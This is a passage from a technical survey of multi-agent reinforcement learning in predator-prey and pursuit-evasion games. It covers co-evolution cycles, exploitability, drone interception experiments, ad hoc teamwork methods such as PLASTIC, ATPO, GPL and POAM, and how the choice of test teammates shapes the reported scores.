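MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times, and DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. Summaries usually compare these two mixed pairings, but the full table is less one-sided. Against MADDPG prey, the two kinds of predators did almost equally well, with 11.0 touches for MADDPG and 10.3 for DDPG. DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey slightly more often than DDPG prey (10.3 against 9.4), so MADDPG did not produce prey that were harder for every predator to catch. Comparing only the teams that trained together would miss the largest difference. In a second version, the prey was twice as fast as the predators, and every pairing averaged fewer than 0.5 touches per episode.

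Researchers rarely use MADDPG itself any more, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), but they have widely adopted the centralised critic.

### Several policies for each agent

Agents that train together tend to learn responses to each other's habits. Lowe and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving each agent several policies and picking one at random for each episode. Each policy learns from its own stored experience to do well on average against the policies the other agents use. In the predator-prey game, each agent had two policies. Across their competitive games, agents with several policies beat agents with one. Two policies are still a small sample of the ways a prey could move, and both come from the same training run.

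Variety also helps by making the prey harder to predict. A MADDPG policy is deterministic, so it always chooses the same action from the same observation. Suppose a cornered prey can dodge left or right and the predator must commit at the same moment. If the prey always goes left, a predator that has learned this catches it every time. If the prey picks a side at random with equal probability, the predator catches it half the time, whichever side the predator chooses.

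Miller and Cliff (1994), in *Co-Evolution of Pursuit and Evasion I*, call adaptive unpredictability "protean" behaviour and describe it in many animals. In one experiment with bats, moths that tumbled erratically escaped 40 per cent more often than those that did not. Game theorists have proved that such random choices, called mixed strategies, are optimal in many pursuit games. Picking a new policy for each episode makes an agent less predictable from one chase to the next, but what it sees still determines its movements within a chase.

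### Going round in circles

Before deep learning, researchers evolved predators and prey together, an approach called competitive co-evolution. They hoped for an arms race in which each side's progress would force the other to improve. In Haynes and Sen's experiments, the arms race stopped immediately because the predators could not adapt to prey that ran in a straight line. In other experiments, the two sides often cycled through the same strategies without lasting improvement.

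In the clearest example, *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano simulated two small wheeled robots in a walled square arena 47 centimetres wide. The predator had a camera, and the prey could move twice as fast but sensed only objects within 3 or 4 centimetres. The predator won if it touched the prey within 50 seconds. Two populations of 100 neural networks evolved for 100 generations, and each robot competed against the best opponents of the ten previous generations.

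Both sides kept returning to two broad strategies. This table shows who usually won:

| | Prey stays still near a wall | Prey keeps moving fast |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | Predator | Prey |
| Predator waits and ambushes | Prey | Predator |

If a predator chases a prey that stays still, the prey does better by running. The predator then does better by waiting for the prey to come close. Once the predator waits, the prey is safest staying still, and the predator then does better by chasing. Each change is an improvement against the current opponent, but after four changes both sides are back to their original strategies.

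In the best of the ten runs, the prey adopted running in generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98. On average across all ten runs, neither side got better at beating the full range of opponents.

The cycle depends on forgetting. While all the prey are running, a predator gains nothing from being able to find one that hides, so mutations can destroy that ability without lowering its score. Neural networks that learn by trial and error have the same weakness, since training against the current opponent can overwrite what worked against earlier ones. A predator that could recognise both kinds of prey and respond to each would break the cycle. The prey did find a partial combination, circling until it sensed the predator and then running, but this failed when the predator approached from the rear left or rear right, where the prey had no sensors.

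When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a wide-angle camera, both predator and prey improved for many generations, perhaps because the prey could now refine one strategy and no longer had to switch to another.

Another remedy is to keep old opponents in training. In a "Hall of Fame", an idea from Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew, each new robot competes against opponents from all previous generations. This made strategies last longer, and the robots beat more and more of the past opponents from their own run. But when the prey had cameras, robots evolved without the Hall of Fame tended to beat those evolved with it, although results varied a lot between runs. An archive contains only opponents from one run, so robots can specialize in beating them.

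### How to tell whether the predators have improved

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, distinguish improvement against current opponents (local progress), past opponents (historical progress) and all possible opponents (global progress). Ordinary training scores don't reliably show any of these, because the opponents change. Replaying the latest predators against earlier prey from the same run tests historical progress, and the Hall of Fame looked best on this test.

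To test global progress, researchers need prey that were not used in training. A fixed set of such prey gives every method the same test, so a higher score can only come from better predators. The set should include prey from other training runs and other methods, as well as simple scripted prey.

Simione and Nolfi built a similar check into evolution. They kept 80 predators and 80 prey. In each phase, ten members of one population evolved against ten opponents chosen for their strength and their different weaknesses. The program then ranked the original 80 and the ten evolved robots against all 80 opponents and kept the best 80. A robot that improved against the ten opponents but got worse against the other 70 tended to drop out. They report that this led to long-term global progress, which earlier experiments had not achieved. However, the other 70 opponents influence which robots survive,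 so they can't also serve as the final test.

No list of opponents is complete. A predator may catch every prey in the test set and still have a weakness that another prey could use. Exploitability measures this. If u(π, e) is the predator's success rate with policy π against a prey e, and v is the best rate that any policy can guarantee against all prey,

exploitability(π) = v − min u(π, e)

where the minimum is over every possible prey. Suppose that in the robots' game the side with the favourable strategy wins 80 per cent of the time. A predator that always chases wins 80 per cent against a test set of prey that stay still, but only 20 per cent against a runner. A predator that chooses between chasing and waiting by a coin toss wins 50 per cent against either. No predator can guarantee more, so the chaser's exploitability is 30 points and the coin-tosser's is zero.

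Searching every possible prey policy is infeasible in a large game. Researchers can instead freeze the predators, train a new prey against only them, and measure how far the predators' score falls. This drop is a lower bound on how far the best possible prey could lower the score, because a prey that fails to escape may have been poorly trained.

### A drone that can't catch a hovering target

Recent drone experiments show how much these tests matter. Most of the experiments involve one pursuer and one evader, so they test competition rather than teamwork.

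Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated drone with a net to catch another drone of equal agility. Both learned at the same time, each against the latest version of the other. The researchers then tested the pursuer against two evaders that it had not met in training, one that hovered in place and one that steered away from the pursuer and the walls. They also tested two standard guidance rules. One flies straight at the target, and the other, proportional navigation, steers according to how the direction to the target is changing. These are the percentages of evaders caught within ten seconds in a 40-metre-wide arena, over 10,000 episodes per pairing:

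| Pursuer | Hovering evader | Scripted fleeing evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pursuit | 100 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Proportional navigation | 97.5 | 68.8 | 49.2 |
| Learned | 20.7 | 34.0 | 66.5 |

The learned pursuer was the best against the evader it had trained with and the worst against a target that didn't move. Most of its failures against the hovering drone were timeouts. Gavin and colleagues suggest that it had probably never trained against a stationary target, since its training partner was always trying to escape. The learned pursuer caught 90.7 per cent of hovering targets in an arena 8 metres wide, where the training evader had less room and was probably nearly still more often.

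The table suggests that the two drones were not approaching an equilibrium. The evader could have cut its chance of capture from 66.5 to 20.7 per cent by hovering, so the pursuer was highly exploitable. Gavin and colleagues take a different view because both drones' training scores eventually levelled off, which they see as a sign that the pair was approaching an equilibrium.

### Training against a collection of opponents

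Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, kept all the earlier opponents. They trained pursuers and evaders for 13 generations. In each generation, both sides learned against a frozen collection of opponents from earlier generations, along with some hand-written controllers that stayed in the collection throughout. One version picked opponents uniformly. The other favoured difficult ones, choosing opponent j with probability

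pⱼ = 0.7 / N + 0.3 × cⱼ² / Σ c²

where N is the number of opponents and cⱼ is the share of games the learner fails to win against opponent j. If a pursuer beats four evaders in 90, 90, 50 and 30 per cent of games, it meets them in about 18, 18, 27 and 37 per cent of episodes. The uniform part ensures that it keeps practising against opponents it already beats, which protects against forgetting.

In tests against learned opponents, both versions balanced pursuit and evasion better than training against only the latest opponent did, and the version that favoured difficult opponents scored highest. Both also had higher average success from varied starting positions and after retraining in a larger arena. The researchers then ran the policies, without further training, on real 40-gram drones in 42 flights against scripted, learned and human-controlled opponents.

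*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complicated result. Its pursuer scores by keeping the evader within 3 metres and inside a 60-degree field of view, without having to touch it. Under ordinary self-play, where both sides always train against the latest opponent, the final pursuer kept its own training partner in view 91 per cent of the time in one run and 79 per cent in another, up from 16 per cent at the start. By this measure, the pursuer appears to have improved greatly.

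Although the score between training partners rose, the final pursuer did worse than an earlier one against a fixed evader. Tang and colleagues froze the evader from update 10,000 and matched it with pursuers from different stages. In the first run, the pursuer from update 10,000 kept it in view 72.8 per cent of the time, and the final pursuer only 53.6 per cent. In the second run, the figure fell from 71.2 to 42.7 per cent. Some of this drop is expected, because the pursuer from update 10,000 had been training against that evader. But the evaders also got worse against a scripted pursuer, which kept them in view 4 per cent of the time at update 5,000 and 12.3 per cent at the end, more than at the start of self-play. The rising score between partners therefore came at least partly from weaker evaders.

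Tang and colleagues also trained drones against past opponents, chosen either uniformly or with a preference for those that the learner lost to. All three methods had the same amount of experience. Which evaders were best depended on the test:

- The scripted pursuer kept the self-play evaders in view 12.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.1 and 5.3 per cent for evaders that had trained against past opponents. By this test, self-play was the worst method.
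- Against learned pursuers from all three methods, weighted equally, self-play evaders spent the least time in view. By this test, self-play was the best.

Self-play also produced the best pursuers on average against learned evaders, although pursuers that had practised more against difficult past opponents did better against evaders from the other two methods. These comparisons used only two runs per method, so small differences mean little. The disagreement with Sánchez Roncero and colleagues may come partly from differences between the tasks and from the hand-written controllers in their collection. With a fixed amount of training, practising against old opponents also leaves less time for current ones.

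### Unfamiliar maps

Some researchers train against an opponent that already plays optimally, so its strategy doesn't change during training. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) does this for pursuit on graphs, where players move from node to node as in cops and robbers. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from captured positions, can compute an optimal evader for each training map. The pursuers learn on many maps so they can play on a new one without further training.

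In one example, two learned pursuers caught an optimal evader on a dungeon map that was not used in training. Pursuers that always took the shortest path to the evader looped from step 9 to step 29 and failed to catch it. A learned evader also led shortest-path pursuers into a loop, although it had never trained against them. These are single games, so they don't show how often the policies succeed.

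Pursuers that can catch an optimal evader may still fail to catch a weaker one, because an optimal evader visits only some of the possible positions and the pursuers may respond badly in the others. A test set should therefore also include evaders that play badly, such as one that stands still.

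## Joining a team of unfamiliar predators

A predator can meet unfamiliar teammates as well as unfamiliar prey. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has not trained with and cannot control. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed this problem as a challenge to AI researchers. Stone and colleagues expected robots and programs to work increasingly with others they had never met, with no chance to agree on a strategy first.

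*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions. The agent can't coordinate with its teammates in advance, it can't change their policies, and all of them want the shared task done. The agent may still know something about its teammates, for example from watching similar teams play.

Predators that train together often do badly with strangers because they settle on conventions. Suppose each of four predators always takes the same side of the prey. There are 24 ways to assign the sides, and all of them work equally well, so nothing in training favours one over another. If a predator from a separately trained team replaces one of the four, it has a one in four chance of covering the missing side. If two predators come from each team, they have a one in six chance of covering all four sides, even though both teams hunt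 perfectly on their own. Researchers call a test that combines separately trained agents cross-play.

### How to score a newcomer

Stone and colleagues proposed a procedure for testing such an agent, which later pursuit studies adopted:

1. Pick a task at random, such as a set of starting positions.
2. Pick a team at random from a pool, leaving out teams that score below a set minimum.
3. Remove one member at random and put the tested agent in its place.
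4. Record the whole team's score.

Repeating this many times gives the agent's average score over teams and tasks. The score measures the whole team's performance, because there is usually no direct way to measure one member's teamwork. Comparing two newcomers is fair if both join the same teams on the same tasks. The minimum in step 2 excludes teams too weak for any newcomer to help and reduces the number of trials needed.

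Barrett, Stone and Kraus (2011) ran the first experiments of this kind in *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain*. Four predators had to surround a randomly moving prey on a torus. They moved at the same time, saw everyone's position and could not send messages. The researchers reused the same starting positions, prey moves and collision tie-breaks for every newcomer, so two newcomers that made the same moves would get the same result.

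### Teammates written by hand and by students

The researchers wrote four types of teammate. The last column gives the average time that four predators of one type need for a capture on a 5-by-5 board:

| Type | Where each predator heads | Steps to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The nearest free square beside the prey | 7.74 |
| Teammate-aware | A square assigned by distance, with the farthest predator choosing first | 7.41 |
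| Greedy probabilistic | As greedy, but sometimes by a longer route | 12.88 |
| Probabilistic destinations | A new random spot at every step, in a circle that tightens around the prey | 9.19 |

A teammate-aware predator that is already beside the prey may give up its square to a teammate that is farther away, because it assumes the others will do the same.

A pool written by researchers who have ad hoc teamwork in mind could be biased, so the study also used predators from a university course on agent design. The students had to write a whole team that caught the prey as quickly as possible, and nobody mentioned unfamiliar teammates to them. Of the 41 teams, 12 met the minimum standard of a capture within 15 steps on the 5-by-5 board. The best team took 4.05 steps. It checked every way of assigning its four predators to the four squares around the prey and chose the one with the shortest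 total distance. Another student assigned each predator a fixed side of the prey according to its number, the sort of convention that fails with unfamiliar teammates.

### What a mismatch costs

The 2011 experiments included a cross-play test between two of the hand-written types. The researchers put one predator into a team with three teammate-aware ones on the 5-by-5 board. These are the average steps to capture:

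| How the newcomer chose its moves | Believed its teammates were teammate-aware (correct) | Believed its teammates were greedy (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the behaviour it believed they had | 7.41 | 13.75 |
| Planned exactly | 5.66 | 9.92 |
| Planned by simulation | 5.92 | 9.97 |

Predators that work well with their own type can do poorly in a mixed team. Four greedy predators capture the prey in 7.74 steps on average and four teammate-aware predators in 7.41, but a team of one greedy and three teammate-aware predators takes 13.75.

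Suppose a greedy newcomer stands on the western square beside the prey, and the farthest teammate has chosen that square. The teammates' rule sends the newcomer to the open southern square, so none of them goes there. But the newcomer stays where it is, the farthest teammate keeps heading west, and the southern square stays open.

The middle column also shows that a newcomer that knows its teammates' type can do better than copy them. Planning exactly saved almost two steps. The planner worked out what the other three would do and chose its moves to fit, including moves that none of them would have made.

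### Working out who the teammates are

A newcomer usually has to learn during the hunt how its teammates behave. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues generalized the earlier methods into an algorithm called PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation). In the pursuit version, the agent starts with several models of how a teammate might behave, each giving a probability for every move in every position. The agent initially considers the models equally likely, then repeatedly plans a move, observes its teammates, and updates its beliefs.

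The usual tool for the update is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the belief in each model by the probability that the model gave to the observed moves. This goes wrong when no model is exactly right. Suppose a teammate behaves like the greedy type in 19 steps out of 20. The greedy model gives the odd move a probability of 0, so its belief drops to 0 and can never recover. PLASTIC uses a gentler rule:

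new belief ∝ old belief × (1 − η × loss), where loss = 1 − P(observed moves | model)

Here η is at most 0.5, and the beliefs are rescaled to add up to 1. With η = 0.5, the greedy model in the example keeps its full weight for 19 steps and loses half of it on the one step it predicts wrongly. A uniform model, which gives all five moves equal probability, has a loss of 0.8 at every step, which cuts its weight by 40 per cent each time. After 20 steps, the greedy model is ahead by about 14,000 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the uniform model would have ended up ahead.

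The agent chooses each move using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the hunt. For each simulation, the agent draws one model of its teammates according to its current beliefs, and the simulated teammates follow that model until the hunt ends. If they switched models at every step, they would end up in positions that none of the models predicts. During the search, the agent also explores moves it has rarely tried. It then takes the move with the best average result.

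Exact planning is possible only on small boards. On the 5-by-5 board it took about 12 hours, while simulation took less than 10 seconds per episode. The 20-by-20 board has about 10 trillion states, so the researchers used only simulation there.

### Captures with known and unknown teammates

Barrett and colleagues counted how many times a team caught the prey in 500 steps, moving the prey to a random place after each capture. They averaged over 1,000 trials. The baseline was a newcomer that behaves exactly like its teammates.

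| Board and teammates | What the newcomer knew | Captures, planning | Captures, copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5, greedy | Their exact behaviour | 92.82 | 67.77 |
| 5 by 5, teammate-aware | Their exact behaviour | 81.04 | 63.88 |
| 20 by 20, greedy probabilistic | Their exact behaviour | 15.07 | 6.12 |
| 20 by 20, probabilistic destinations | Their exact behaviour | 14.47 | 2.60 |
| 20 by 20, student teams | Only the four hand-written models | 13.36 | 9.97 |

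The first four rows test planning alone, because the newcomer had the right model from the start. The figures for the small board come from exact planning, and simulation gave similar results (91.68 and 80.45). Only the last row tests the newcomer with teammates it had never seen, which came from 29 of the 31 student teams in a later course. The newcomer still caught 34 per cent more prey than the student's own fourth predator did in the same position.

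The largest gain, from 2.60 captures to 14.47, reflects the weak baseline as much as the newcomer's skill. Four predators that keep changing their destinations take almost 200 steps per capture on the large board, so one careful planner has a lot of room to improve the result. The teammates also limit how well the team can do. In the 2011 experiments, three greedy predators with a perfect partner still needed 5.19 steps on the small board, compared with 4.05 for the best student team.

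A newcomer may know that its teammates belong to one of the four types without knowing which. In 2011, having to identify the type slowed captures only slightly. Among predators with probabilistic destinations on the 20-by-20 board, a newcomer that planned its moves needed 27.83 steps per capture when it had to identify the type and 26.14 when it knew it, while one that copied its teammates needed 173.46. In mixed teams, each of the three teammates could be of any type, which gave 64 possible combinations. The planner needed 20.19 steps with these teams, while a newcomer that copied a random type needed 96.32.

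### Why the wrong models still helped

The hand-written models described the students' predators poorly. Barrett and colleagues measured how well the newcomer could predict its teammates before the hunt, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than treating all moves as equally likely. With the four hand-written models and the 29 student teams, the score was 0.098.

A planner can work with such models for several reasons. It plans again at every step, so a wrong prediction affects one move before the agent can correct it. It can also revise its beliefs about which model fits. In the 2011 tests, a newcomer that stuck to any one of the four behaviours did much worse than the student's own predator, and only the one that kept adjusting its beliefs did better. When the teammates' real behaviour was random, planning with the wrong model hurt performance far less than it did with the predictable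 types, probably because the plan already had to allow for several possible moves.

A stranger result from 2011 supports the same conclusion. On the 5-by-5 board, the four hand-written models barely helped the newcomer with student teams, which took 10.26 steps per capture compared with 10.40 with the student's own fourth predator. When the newcomer also learned a model during the hunt, from about 27 observed moves, the time fell to 7.98 steps. By the end of an episode, the newcomer put two thirds of its belief in this learned model, though the model's predictions were right only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among five moves.

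They suggest that the extra model mainly kept the newcomer from getting stuck. Suppose every hand-written model predicts that a teammate will step aside, but the teammate never does. A planner with only those models keeps waiting. After the teammate has stayed put three times, the extra model predicts that it will stay again, so the planner goes around it.

Learning from earlier teams works better than relying on hand-written models. Barrett and colleagues had the newcomer watch each of the 29 student teams for 50,000 steps and build a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions about the position that ends in a predicted move. In the fairest test, the newcomer joined each team with models of only the other 28. It still beat copying, but did worse than a newcomer that had also watched the current team. Because the 29 students had taken the same course, their predators might have resembled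 each other, so the researchers also tested the models on the 12 teams from the earlier course. The newcomer again did much better than copying.

A few observations of the current team also help if the agent combines them with what it knows about earlier teams. An agent that had watched each earlier team for 50,000 steps and its new teammates for 100 did better than one that used only its models of the earlier teams. Ten steps of watching the new teammates worked about as well as 100.

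### What the newcomer could rely on

The newcomer in these experiments had three advantages that real robots often lack. It knew the rules exactly, including how the prey moves and how the game settles collisions, so only the teammates' behavior was uncertain in its simulations. It saw the whole board at every step. And its teammates never learned, so although they reacted to its position, the way they reacted did not change from one hunt to the next.

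If the teammates learn, the problem changes because the newcomer can try to lead them. *An Analysis Framework for Ad Hoc Teamwork Tasks* (Barrett and Stone, 2012) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose one of two actions and earn a reward only if their choices match. The partner either always picks the first action or copies the newcomer's previous action.

Suppose a newcomer and its partner play ten rounds, with a reward of 0.5 for matching on the first action and 1 for matching on the second. The partner either copies the newcomer's previous action or always plays the first. Staying with the first action earns the newcomer 5 in total with either partner. Switching to the second earns 9 with a copier, because they miss only one round. If the partner never changes, the newcomer needs two failed rounds to find out, then returns to the first action and ends up with 4.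 When both kinds of partner are equally likely, switching earns 6.5 on average, so the test is worth making.

Barrett and Stone also describe a pursuit version in which two predators, the newcomer and its partner, catch the prey by occupying any two squares beside it. Each picks one behaviour for a whole chase. The partner picks the best response to what the newcomer has done in earlier chases, so the newcomer may eventually gain from a behaviour that doesn't help at first.

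### When the newcomer sees only part of the board

Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2022), in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, dropped the assumption of full sight. Their algorithm, ATPO, short for ad hoc teamwork under partial observability, never sees its teammates' actions or any reward. It has a library of models, each describing one combination of task and teammate. Before the hunt, it solves each model separately, which produces a policy that is good if that model is right. During the hunt, it does the following at every step:

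1. For each model, it keeps a set of probabilities for where everyone is.
2. It chooses a move by mixing the policies, giving each one the weight of its model.
3. It makes a new observation and multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that observation.

Suppose two models of a teammate assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 to seeing it on a neighbouring square. If both models start with a weight of 0.5, one such sighting raises the first model's weight to 0.75, a second to 0.9, and a third to 0.96. The agent has inferred which kind of teammate it has without observing the teammate's actions directly.

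The pursuit tests used a 5-by-5 board on which the newcomer and one teammate had to surround a moving prey. The teammate followed one of three behavior types from Barrett's work: greedy, teammate-aware or probabilistic destinations. The newcomer's observations became less reliable with distance. ATPO took almost exactly as many steps as an agent that knew its teammate's type and had equally unreliable observations.

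In another game, Night-time Pursuit, two predators had to catch two sleeping prey at the same time. The newcomer could see only neighbouring squares and did not know where the prey slept. ATPO did a little worse than the agent that knew the answer.

Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Making Friends in the Dark*, extended the tests to 11 kinds of game, with 32 trials per method. The table gives the pursuit results on a scale where 0 is a newcomer that moves at random and 100 is one that sees everything and knows the task and its teammate:

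| What the newcomer did not know | Models in the library | Knew the right model | ATPO | Followed a random model at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 4 | 94 | 87 | 42 |
| The teammate's type | 2 | 97 | 96 | 91 |
| Both | 8 | 92 | 89 | 21 |

ATPO scores high in all three rows, but the middle row is weak evidence that it can identify its teammates. A newcomer that picked one of the two models at random at every step scored 91 there, so the two kinds of teammate must have needed much the same help. With only 32 trials, the gap between 91 and 96 could also be chance. The other rows do test identification, because guessing there loses more than half of the possible gain.

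Across all the games, the right model became the most likely one after about five steps on average. Its weight reached 70 per cent after ten steps and 90 per cent after 20, so a short chase may end before the right model has a high weight.

ATPO's library always contained the correct model, unlike the newcomer's set of models when it met the student teams. The method is also slow to prepare. On a board with 25 squares and two predators, solving one pursuit model with both the task and the teammate varying took about three hours, so a library of eight took about a day.

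*RecBayes* (2025) addresses the same problem on larger boards, using a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations. Its tests include a predator-prey game with three kinds of team. As with ATPO, the newcomer has to identify the team, the task, or both.

### Teams that change size

In all of these experiments the number of teammates is fixed. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) lets teammates with different fixed policies join and leave without notice during an episode. One of its three test games is Wolfpack, in which wolves earn more for a capture when other wolves are near.

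A changing team causes trouble for an ordinary neural network, which needs an input of fixed length. It also changes what the newcomer should do, since a fifth wolf may make waiting for company worthwhile. Graph-based policy learning, or GPL, has three parts that work for any number of teammates:

- A network with a memory watches each teammate and summarises its behaviour as a list of numbers, which plays the part of Barrett's types.
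- A second network predicts each teammate's next move from these summaries.
- A third estimates the newcomer's return for a joint action, as a sum of one term for each agent and one for each pair.

The third part has the same form as the deep coordination graphs that solved the catch grid. Because all the agents share the same networks, a new wolf only adds terms to the sum.

The difference lies in how GPL uses the sum. In a coordination graph, all the agents are on one team and can agree on the best joint action. A newcomer can't make such an agreement, so it takes an average over what its teammates are likely to do:

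value of my move = Σ (probability of the teammates' moves) × (value of the joint action)

Suppose a wolf can hunt alone for a return of 2, or wait for a packmate and get 6 if the packmate comes and nothing if it doesn't. The best joint action is for the wolf to wait and the packmate to come. But if the packmate comes only 30 per cent of the time, waiting returns 1.8 on average, so the wolf should hunt alone. A learner that assumed the best about its packmate would wait and earn less on average. Optimism about partners can backfire in a random environment for the same reason.

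GPL earned significantly higher returns than the alternatives in most of the learning tasks, and it performed better with team sizes not seen in training. The alternatives included MADDPG and versions of GPL that fed the predicted moves into a single network as extra inputs. In their analysis, Rahman and colleagues attribute the advantage to the terms for pairs, which let the newcomer work out how much of its return came from its teammates' moves. Like PLASTIC, this version of GPL needs to see the whole state. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) extends GPL to newcomers that see only part of the state.

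### Several newcomers at once

Several robots from the same company might join a team together. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) studies teams in which the designer controls some of the agents, and the number they control varies from one episode to the next. This setting includes ordinary ad hoc teamwork, where the designer controls one agent, and team training, where the designer controls all of them.

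Wang and colleagues use a small game to show why training one good newcomer and copying it isn't enough. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The strangers choose 1 with probability 1/3.

- With one newcomer and two strangers, the team wins with probability 4/9 whatever the newcomer does. If it chooses 1, both strangers have to choose 0, which has probability 4/9. If it chooses 0, exactly one of them has to choose 1, which also has probability 4/9.
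- With two copies of that newcomer and one stranger, the best that identical independent policies can do is again 4/9, when both choose 1 with probability 1/3. If training happened to teach the newcomer to choose 1 every time, which was just as good when it was alone, the team now never wins.
- If one newcomer always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, which has probability 2/3.

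In the pursuit game, two identical newcomers may both go for the same gap beside the prey. Training them together can teach them to split up.

Wang and colleagues' method, POAM, gives every controlled agent the same network. One part of it compresses what the agent has seen so far into a short description of its teammates. This part learns to predict the teammates' observations and actions, which are available during training. The policy takes the description as an extra input, so the same agent can behave differently with different teams. POAM also uses the unfamiliar teammates' experience to help train the network that estimates how good a situation is, because these teammates are usually more competent than the controlled agents at first.

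One of the test games is a version of simple tag in which the pursuers earn a reward of 1 only if at least two of them touch the evader at the same time. The unfamiliar teammates came from teams trained with five different methods, including independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX. In cross-play tests, Wang and colleagues found that these teams had different habits, and that even teams trained with the same method had learned incompatible conventions. POAM usually learned faster and reached higher returns than methods that ignore the teammates' identity, and it did better with strangers it had not trained with.

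*Shapley Machine* (2025) works on the same problem with the theory behind the Shapley value, and uses the same tag game.

### Training with varied partners

The methods so far try to identify the teammates. Another approach is to train an agent with so many different partners that it does reasonably well with anyone. Most of this work goes under the name of zero-shot coordination, which Mirsky and colleagues treat as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all the agents receive the same reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, review the main methods:

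- *Other-play* changes the labels for one partner during training. On a torus, a designer could rotate the board by a random quarter-turn for each predator. "I take the north side" then means something different to each of them, so they can't rely on it. The method does nothing if the game has no such symmetry or the designer doesn't know about it.
- *Fictitious co-play* trains several teams separately and saves copies of them at different stages. It then trains one agent to work with all the copies, from beginners to experts.
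- Other methods add a reward for being different, so that the partners in the collection don't all behave alike.

An agent can have a good average score over such a collection and still fail with some partners. Suppose it scores 8 with each of four partners, and further training raises its score to 12 with three of them but lowers it to 0 with the fourth. The average rises from 8 to 9, although the agent is now useless to the fourth partner. Li and colleagues call this cooperative incompatibility. Their method, COLE, records how well each pair of policies works together and directs training towards the partners that the agent handles badly.

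COLE was tested in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen. In a study with 130 people, participants preferred COLE's agent as a partner over agents from earlier methods. These results may not carry over to the pursuit game, which has four predators instead of two cooks, and where one predator's mistake can undo the work of the other three.

Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, address the risk that a newcomer may do damage while it learns about its teammates. Their method learns from records of earlier play rather than by trial and error in the team. It is also given a list of candidate policies and a limit on some unwanted behaviour, such as collisions. It uses part of the records to estimate each teammate's type and the rest to calculate how often each candidate would break the limit, with a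 safety margin that depends on the amount of data.

The method discards every candidate it can't show to be safe with the required confidence, for example 95 per cent, and returns the best of those that remain. If none remain, it reports that there is no solution. The guarantee holds only if the teammates behave as they did in the records, so it fails with teammates that learn.

### How the choice of test teammates shapes the result

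An ad hoc teamwork score depends on the pool of teammates used in the test. PLASTIC's advantage over copying ranged from 27 per cent with good teammates on a small board to more than fivefold with poor ones on a large board. Raising the minimum standard for the pool would shrink the advantage, because a newcomer has less room to improve a strong team.

How similar the teammates are matters as much as how good they are. If they all need the same help, as the two types in ATPO's test nearly did, an agent can score well without identifying its teammates. A simple check is to include a newcomer that picks its model at random, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, or one that always plays the single policy that is best on average. If these do almost as well as the adaptive agent, the pool of teammates is too uniform to test adaptation.

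Studies also reuse each other's pools of teammates. ATPO's 2022 tests used three of the types that Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2011, and one of the three strategies in *RecBayes* has the same name and much the same description as their probabilistic destinations. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but some of the progress over fourteen years could be in recognising a handful of short programs. Student teams and teams trained by several methods provide better evidence, especially when the test teammates come from a source that the agent never learned from, such as a different course.

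Finally, the average depends on how many teammates of each kind the pool contains. Suppose two newcomers get these numbers of captures:

| | Teams that make room | Teams that stand their ground | Teams that move erratically | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer X | 16 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Newcomer Y | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10.7 |

X is slightly better if the three kinds are equally common. If half the teams move erratically and the other two kinds make up a quarter each, X averages 9 captures and Y 10.5. The evaluation procedure also lets designers use the worst case instead of the average, and there Y makes 10 captures to X's 3. Reporting a separate score for each kind of teammate, as Barrett and colleagues did for their four hand-written types, lets readers weight the scores by the mixture they expect to meet.

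## Does a high score show cooperation?

When a paper reports a higher score on a pursuit game, readers may take it as support for three separate claims. Each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The team catches prey | Captures of prey it did not train with, compared with what a simple hand-written rule achieves |
| Its members coordinate | A test that changes or removes a teammate, or a comparison with predators that can't coordinate |
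| The method would work elsewhere | Several training runs on several games, with rival methods tuned equally well |

A team can meet one of these standards and fail another. Korf's greedy predators caught their prey every time without messages or a plan.

### Do trained predators influence one another?

Barton and colleagues ran their simple tag experiment to find out whether trained predators coordinate or merely score well. The experiment included two hand-written teams. The "Chasers" ignore each other, while simulated springs link the movements of the "Spring" predators, so they are certain to influence each other.

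The measure, convergent cross mapping, comes from ecology. It uses a recording of the positions of predators A and B at every step. For each moment, the method finds other moments when A's recent positions were similar, and uses B's positions at those moments to estimate B's position at the original one. If the estimates are good and improve as the recording gets longer, A's movements contain information about B's, which suggests that B influenced A. Barton and colleagues define collaboration as the amount of this influence.

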